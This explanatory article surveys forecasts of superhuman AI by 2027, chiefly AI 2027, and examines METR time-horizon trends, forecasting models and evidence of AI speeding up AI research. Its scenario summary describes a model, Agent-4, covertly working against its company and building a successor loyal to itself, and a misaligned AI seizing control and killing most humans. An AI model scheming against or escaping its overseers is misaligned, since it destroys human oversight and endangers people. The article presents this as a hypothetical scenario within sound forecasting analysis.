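# Forecasts of superhuman AI and robot factories around 2027, and how to judge them

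## What do the 2027 forecasts claim?

Since 2024, several AI researchers and company heads have published forecasts in which AI systems overtake the best human AI researchers in or around 2027. In the boldest, AI systems direct factories where robots build more robots within another year or so. The most widely read forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post about the group's later work, millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance.

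Two other forecasts come up almost as often. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a long essay series called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given dates in essays and public statements. All of these forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The AI Futures Project predicts an impact larger than the Industrial Revolution's within a decade.

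### One date, five claims

The 2027 forecasts contain up to five claims: automated coding, superhuman AI research, superintelligence, AI-directed robot factories, and human loss of control. People often treat these as a single claim because each development leads to another in the scenario, but they need different evidence, and some could come true without the rest.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the AI Futures Project's regular revisions, defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By this definition, an AC may still make mistakes. The 2025 scenario used an older milestone, the superhuman coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines as a system that does the coding side of AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. A superhuman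 coder does not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

That decision is part of research, which is why a coder is not yet a researcher. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It needs research taste, a sense of what to study next and what to learn from the result.

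Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. The AI Futures Project uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean the same thing. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader on the project's blog objected that such definitions are useless until someone specifies what "virtually" means, just as "almost the speed of light" is too vague to be much use to an engineer. The objection is overstated but has some force, because two honest people could disagree by years about when an AI met either definition.

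Forecasts about robot factories are a different kind of claim, because factories need metal, electricity, building sites and machine tools. Forecasters describe an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical production grows rapidly. They measure its pace by the robot doubling time, which is how long robots and the industry that makes them take to double their own number.

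Loss of control depends on what goals the AI systems have and whether people can still correct the systems or switch them off, rather than on how capable the systems are. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended.

Arguments about the software claims often use two measures, neither of which applies to factories. The first is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task. The second is a capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one (the ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version (the AECI).

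### The scenario, from 2025 to 2030

Five people wrote *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, recalled writing the first draft in early 2024 in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out how a situation might unfold, and got comments from more than 100 people.

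The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. They can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they are unreliable, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. The authors invent a leading American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain focuses on AI that helps with AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress 50% faster, so the company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. By the end of that year, a cheaper version has thrown the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

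In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal it. Agent-3, the superhuman coder, arrives in March. It can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Despite the size of this workforce, algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. The overall pace of progress roughly doubles, because, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes, better algorithms have supplied about half of past progress and more computing power the other half.

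This example shows why labour uplift and acceleration need separate names. Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. A company can have a very large labour uplift but only a modest acceleration. The scenario's "progress multiplier" differs slightly from both. It compares a company's algorithmic progress with what the same company would achieve at the same time without AI.

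After March the story describes an intelligence explosion, rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI that improves AI. By June OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month, and most of its human staff can no longer contribute usefully. The superhuman AI researcher arrives in August, with a progress multiplier of about 25. A researcher vastly better than any human follows in November, and superintelligence arrives in December, with a multiplier of 2,000 according to the AI Futures Project's summary.

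Meanwhile OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the current model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes six to four on whether to keep using the model, and the story splits into two branches, one for each outcome.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and by 2028 that successor advises most of the US government. America and China each open special economic zones, which are exempt from the usual red tape and where AI systems plan production. Human workers build the first factories, following instructions sent to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 these zones produce a million robots a month, and the robot economy doubles in less than a year. In 2029 the two countries agree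 to hand control to a jointly designed AI, which is also misaligned. The robot economy keeps spreading until, in 2030, the AI no longer needs people and kills nearly all of them.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down. OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in readable English, accepts slower research for a while, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028, about four months later than in the "race" ending. This superintelligence does what its overseers want. Robots become commonplace in 2029, poverty disappears, and people begin to settle the solar system. But a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI, and the AI Futures Project leaves open whether they ever give up that control.

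Both endings include automated coding and research, superintelligence and robot factories, at dates within months of each other. They differ in whether humans lose control, which depends on the vote and on whether a few months of safety work is enough. The authors admit that the happier ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and they recommend neither. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. Lifland said on AXRP that they spent some time trying to write a good ending that depended less on luck, but could not make one that felt realistic.

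### How firmly did the authors mean 2027?

*AI 2027* commits to its date less firmly than its title suggests. In a note published with the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that it depicts something like their mode, the single most likely year. Their median dates for AGI, by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the post announcing the project on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast.

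The most likely year for an event can still be an unlikely one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later decades and never. 2027 is the most likely single year, but the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only 20%, and the cumulative chance first passes 50% in 2030. So "2027 is my most likely year", "I give 20% by the end of 2027" and "my median is 2030" can all describe one person's view. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In November 2025 the team added a line to the scenario's front page to clear up confusion about this, and it has since revised its dates more than once.

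The scenario's pace is a separate guess from its starting date. In it, AI takes most of 2027 to go from being a good research engineer to being better than everyone at everything. The AI Futures Project thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, it would take several years.

The scenario's details are even weaker claims, by design. Lifland explained why on AXRP. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will write that nothing happened, every month. That writer would probably be wrong over the five years of the story, because the chance of at least one such event is about 84%. The team therefore included particular events that it considered unlikely. For example, Lifland recalled that the goals it gave its misaligned AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being the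 right ones. One improbable event is therefore weak grounds for criticizing the scenario. The dates and order of the milestones are the claims to judge it by.

### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei said

Aschenbrenner wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible", using "AGI" to mean models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected such models to make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and superintelligence to follow by the end of the decade. He also expected factories to go from human managers to AI managers directing human workers, and then to robots, but he gave no year for this.

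"Strikingly plausible" is hard to score because it could mean 20% or 60%. Forecasters judge one another partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, which they can't measure without numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same phrase in their notes, but for superintelligence by the end of the decade, which is a different event with a different deadline.

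Amodei has been more definite about the late end of his range than the early end. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he wrote that powerful AI, roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In a February 2025 statement on the AI summit in Paris, quoted by Kokotajlo and Lifland, he wrote that AI's capabilities would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". Because he called 2026 or 2027 only possible, he would not be proved wrong if such a system failed to arrive by then. The 2030 limit is a strong claim, and he would have to count it as a miss if that year ended without such a system.

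| Who | What | By when | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated coding (superhuman coder) | March 2027 | Near the most likely year; Lifland's median was 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | Depends on the coder's date; the pace could be about five times slower or faster |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | December 2027 (race) or April 2028 (slowdown) | A fast case; authors' medians ran from 2028 to the early 2030s |
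| AI Futures Project | A million robots a month | During 2028 | "Very uncertain", in the authors' own notes |
| AI Futures Project | Human loss of control | From about the end of 2027, complete by 2030 | In one of two endings, the one they found more plausible |
| Aschenbrenner | AI that does an AI researcher's work | 2027 | "Strikingly plausible", no probability |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence | End of the decade | Expected, no probability |
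| Aschenbrenner | Robot-run factories | No year | Expected some time after superintelligence |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026 or 2027; 2030 at the latest | "Possibly" for the early dates, "almost certainly" for 2030 |

### Right about software, wrong about factories

Only one line in the table gives a date for the factories, and it rests on assumptions that coding benchmarks can't test. The United States builds about a million cars a month. In the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project estimates that converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and then has output heading for a million a month by the middle of 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superintelligent managers convert industry about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War.

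Suppose every software date in the scenario is exactly right, with superintelligence in December 2027, but factories convert only at the wartime pace. The race ending allows about a year between superintelligence and a million robots a month. The wartime pace is a fifth as fast, so that year becomes five, and the robots arrive at the end of 2032. This arithmetic is crude, but it shows that a forecast could be exactly right about software and still be four years off about factories. The authors don't seem firmly committed to the robot dates either. In the slowdown ending they project a million robots a month half a year earlier than the race ending reports that figure, although superintelligence comes four months later.

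Amodei's essay suggests a similar gap. He writes that the speed of the outside world limits how much extra intelligence can accelerate progress, because experiments and hardware take time. His 2025 statement does not predict robot factories, so citing him in support of a robot economy by 2028 goes beyond what he said.

Superintelligence could arrive years before the robot factories, and the AI Futures Project also imagines mass automation without superintelligence. In its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to hold superintelligence back until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that economic growth in this scenario still roughly doubles every year, and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, if it does, gives a 30%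 chance to production of a million robots a month within a year, should give the two together only a 12% chance.

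## How do forecasters arrive at a date such as 2027?

Most of these dates come from extending a trend. A forecaster picks something measurable about AI systems, estimates how fast it is growing, and decides what level it must reach before, say, a company could do without its software engineers. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the rest is arithmetic:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

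The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, or a year at four months each. People who accept this method still get very different dates because they disagree about the doubling time and, even more, about the threshold.

The quantity forecasters use most is the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding, while granting that it has flaws.

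### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It starts from a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade automatically. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average.)

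An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, which works out at h ÷ 4^(1/k). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that gives 3 hours if k is 1, but only about 70 minutes if k is 0.6. The best models of early 2026 were close to the second case.

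The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, which is uncertain. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling choices that the curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to make the slope too shallow. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

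The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a person would need, and AI agents usually finish much faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do half of everything a person does in two hours. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The person in the comparison is also more like a new contractor than an employee who has known the project for years, who might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

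In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, which has 228 tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes on this version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached an hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks.

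In May 2026 METR added an early version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks are eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the suite cannot distinguish a model with a horizon of one week from one with a horizon of one month.

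In November 2026, METR extended its tests with far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as both improving fast and getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

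### Which doubling time?

In METR's data, the doubling time of the 50% horizon depends on the starting year. It is 196 days, or about seven months, for all leading models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. In April 2026, Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of four months and Lifland chose four and a half.

Two re-analyses from late 2026 help show how reliable these figures are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at Kokotajlo's pace. One untested possibility is that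 METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could be wrong as well.

The other re-analysis raises a bigger problem for extrapolating the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found almost no difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's fits since 2023 and 2024 include models that were crossing the easy range (GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes), so some of the recent speed could reflect how little difficulty rises in that range rather than faster progress in AI.

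A rough check suggests that most of the speed-up is real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of one hour, was already past the easy stretch, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later. That is 3.6 doublings in a year, or one about every 100 days. Using the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, gives one doubling about every 150 days, which is still faster than the seven-month trend.

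### From twelve hours to a year of work

Suppose an AI needs a 50% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, before it can replace software engineers. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 2,000 would take a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it will get there in November 2027. Doubling every four months gives July 2028, and every seven months gives May 2030. Forecasters using METR's chart can therefore arrive at 2027 or 2030, depending on the doubling time they assume.

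A 50% success rate is a low standard for replacing a worker, so forecasters often use the 80% horizon instead. That horizon starts at 70 minutes, so reaching a work-year takes 10.7 doublings. The dates become September 2028, September 2029 and May 2032, a delay of ten months at the fastest pace and two years at the slowest. If METR's alternative curves are right and the true starting point is twice as high, each date requires one fewer doubling.

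The threshold matters just as much, and no experiment has settled it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the doubling rate he assumes. He may well be right, but he is judging what coding at an AI company involves, which METR's chart doesn't show. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

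### When each doubling is shorter than the last

In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the AC was mid-2028. With his threshold, a steady doubling every four months gives September 2029. Much of the difference comes from superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

One argument for it is that someone who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills to carry out a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might take several. If the same is true of AI, each doubling of task length at the long end should be easier than the last. Another argument is that an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so a curve that leads to such an AI has to go to infinity at some point.

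Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d, the total for all of them is

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = d ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10d

Infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first interval. With d at four months and a start in February 2026, the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. This doesn't mean an infinitely intelligent machine. It means that task length, as people measure it, would no longer limit the AI at the chosen success rate. For any finite number of doublings n, the time needed is 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which gives these dates for a work-year:

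| Length of first doubling | 50% horizon, steady | 50% horizon, each 10% shorter | 80% horizon, steady | 80% horizon, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | September 2028 | October 2027 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | November 2027 | September 2029 | May 2028 |
| 7 months | May 2030 | March 2029 | May 2032 | January 2030 |

With a four-month doubling time, the 10% shrinkage moves the date in the 80% column from September 2029 to May 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median. Nobody can observe that shrinkage directly, yet it changes the date about as much as whether horizons double every three months or every four.

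The fall in METR's doubling time from 196 days to 89 could reflect doublings that keep shrinking or a single change of pace around 2024. A forum post on METR's January release, *METR Time Horizons*, offers an explanation for a single change. Around then AI companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from tasks with a checkable result. That spending could grow very fast only while it was a small part of the total, so the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In March 2025 METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which, like shrinking doublings, reaches infinity in finite time. That test covered only models released by then, so it missed most of the recent acceleration.

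### titotal's critique

The original *AI 2027* timeline model gave a large role to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do takes less time than the last. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A central complaint was that the model's output hardly depended on its starting conditions, which is almost inevitable when doubling times shrink. If the best AI in February 2026 could manage only tasks that take a person one second, instead of 12 hours, it would be 15 doublings further from tasks that take a work-year. With steady four-month doublings, the date it reached them would slip from July 2028 to September 2033. With doubling times that shrink by 10% each time, the date would slip by only about fifteen months, from November 2027 to February 2029.

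A forecast with this property gets its date mainly from the assumed shape of the curve, and much less from METR's measurements than a reader would expect. The measurements are therefore not strong evidence for the date, although this objection does not show that the curve is wrong.

Lifland read the critique before publication, accepted some points and promised changes to the model's write-up. He had released a revised model earlier that month, which titotal thought was better but still open to most of the objections. In a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that the problems added up to a bad model. Lifland argued that the original model had put only a 45% chance on superexponential growth before counting any help from AI in research,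 and that publishing a flawed model lets other people see where a date comes from and correct it.

That second point is fair, and titotal's critique is the best proof of it. But titotal had the stronger argument about the curve itself. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed disagreement over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, since it "can lead to vastly different predictions". The project had already released a replacement model in December 2025, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The project says much of that change came from expecting less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated.

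### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, has as its main variable effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each increase tenfold, effective compute increases a hundredfold. In the model, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a 10,000-fold increase.

Forecasters use effective compute instead of calendar dates because, when they extend a trend by date, they implicitly assume that everything behind it will continue. If an AC needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the AC is three years away. If chip supplies or money run short and tenfold growth takes two years, the AC is six years away. A forecaster can change the inputs and see how the date changes.

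The first stage of the model ends with the Automated Coder (AC). In the original version, the forecaster chooses the time horizon an AC would need, and the model calculates the corresponding effective compute. Before then, AI help with coding speeds up research somewhat, so AI reaches that threshold sooner.

The second stage concerns research taste. An AC starts with a certain level of taste, which rises with effective compute. The model measures this level in standard deviations above or below the median human researcher. A company replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than the AI's. At first this changes little, because the AI replaces only the weakest. Once the whole company relies on the AI's taste, each further gain raises the company's average directly. The superhuman AI researcher appears during this stage.

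Research effort is then taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can get through, and it feeds back into software efficiency:

growth rate of efficiency = research effort ÷ efficiency^β

The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the easy discoveries run out. If β is 1, a company whose software is twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. In the third stage, the intelligence explosion, growth speeds up if taste improves faster than research gets harder, and slows down if it doesn't. In August 2026 the team added to its model the training runs needed to put software improvements to use, which made very fast explosions less likely in the model.

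The model's first stage draws on years of METR data, but no comparable series exists for research taste. Its date for an automated coder (AC) therefore rests on firmer evidence than its date for an AI that outdoes human researchers.

### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the threshold, because the horizon an AC would need is so uncertain. It prefers coding uplift, which is labour uplift for software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals.

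Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model's central value for the uplift at the AC is 32 instead of 20, which would add only about four months. The method is attractive because a large mistake about this threshold changes the date only a little.

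The estimate of today's uplift is the weak part of Kokotajlo's calculation. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo's calculation gives May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2, and September 2027 with 4.

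Kokotajlo's doubling time rests largely on the Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The team adjusted this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo then moved to five out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. Employees of an AI company may well exaggerate how much its product helps them. The growth is still informative if they always exaggerate by the same proportion, but nobody has checked whether they do.

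A later experiment measured people's progress instead of asking for their impressions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight working hours making a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, which METR assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. If Fable 5's uplift is 1.8 times that of Opus 4.6, whatever that was, then uplift minus 1 grew by a factor of more than 1.8 in the roughly four months between the models' releases. This means a doubling time of less than five months, which fits Kokotajlo's estimate or a faster one. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and that task has a clear score, which suits current AI.

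A forecaster using the revenue method estimates how much an AI company would be earning when it had an AC, then extends the revenue trend to that level. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had reached the $10 billion range by early 2026. If the company would be earning $1 trillion a year when it had an AC (a figure invented for illustration), the same growth would get it there in two years. Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, since customers pay for work that helps them. But it also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips. Growth this fast also has to end soon, because a third such year would bring the company's revenue to $10 trillion, close to a tenth of the world economy.

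The team was surprised that the three methods gave similar dates, and took this as mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and horizons, uplift and revenue all rose with the same few models in the same year. If progress in AI coding stalled, all three dates would probably be wrong.

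The dates still depend heavily on each forecaster's judgement. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, though all three used the same model and data. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the AC would come after October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. In November, the project moved its dates earlier again after METR published its investigation of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but still gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less than a 50% chance.

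### Do benchmark trends lead to general competence?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reject the whole approach. Marcus argues that language models do well on problems resembling their training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere. LeCun argues that systems trained mainly on text lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. If they are right, we could infer little about how well an AI would do other tasks from a horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tasks.

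Some results of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this view. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof is correct, Claude did something that no text in its training data contained. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found similar exponential growth in horizons outside programming, including in self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though at very different levels and with less reliable data.

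A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes both well suited to reinforcement learning. The sceptics' case is much stronger where checking is difficult. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

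In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues from internal data from OpenAI and Google that the gap between the charts and real work is widening. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates on the company's own research tasks that rose a good deal between March and October, so AI is getting better at messy work too, from a lower base.

The objection matters more for some milestones than for others. An Automated Coder mostly needs to write software that works, which a computer can often test. For that milestone, METR's trend is relevant evidence, even if the date it gives is uncertain by several years. A superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, which includes choosing good experiments, and it can take months to find out whether a choice was good. Designing a useful evaluation is a small example of that skill, and in November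 2026 the models METR tested could not do it.

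## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An AI can write the code for experiments, run them overnight and find the bugs even if it can't choose good experiments itself. If that help is large enough, AI progress will speed up well before any AI replaces a researcher. Until November 2026, most of the evidence came from AI companies' reports about themselves. That month, METR published an investigation done inside Anthropic, which concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google the same month to argue that AI is reliable only on research tasks that would take a person a few minutes.

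### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers did the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code volumes, spending on AI agents and staff survey results. The researchers also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to METR's account, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews covered a wide range of topics but left out the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic held back relevant data in a few cases.

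The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as much in one year as they had in the previous two.

This does not mean the models are twice as good. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives a rule of thumb for Epoch AI's similar index: five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, if a company's models went from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 19 (invented numbers), their time horizon would go from doubling twice a year to doubling almost four times a year.

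Anthropic had published lower estimates of at least 1.5x with its model Opus 5.5 in September, then 1.7x with Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hasn't otherwise changed. Zvi thinks the internal models rule this out, but nobody outside the company can test them.

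Most of the METR staff on the project believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x, which is a wider range than METR's confidence interval. They see reasons the figure could be too high or too low. The AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index has at times understated the growth in real-world impact.

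The 1.9x figure may also be too high because its baseline is Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, which METR says may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. If a normal pace would have been a quarter faster than Anthropic's in those years, the figure falls to about 1.5x.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

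METR is confident that greater use of computing power doesn't explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster. The company's training compute kept growing, but its growth did not speed up enough to account for the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses that this share is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

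Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response to METR, conclude that AI is now making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. A simple formula gives the same result:

acceleration due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (total acceleration − 1)

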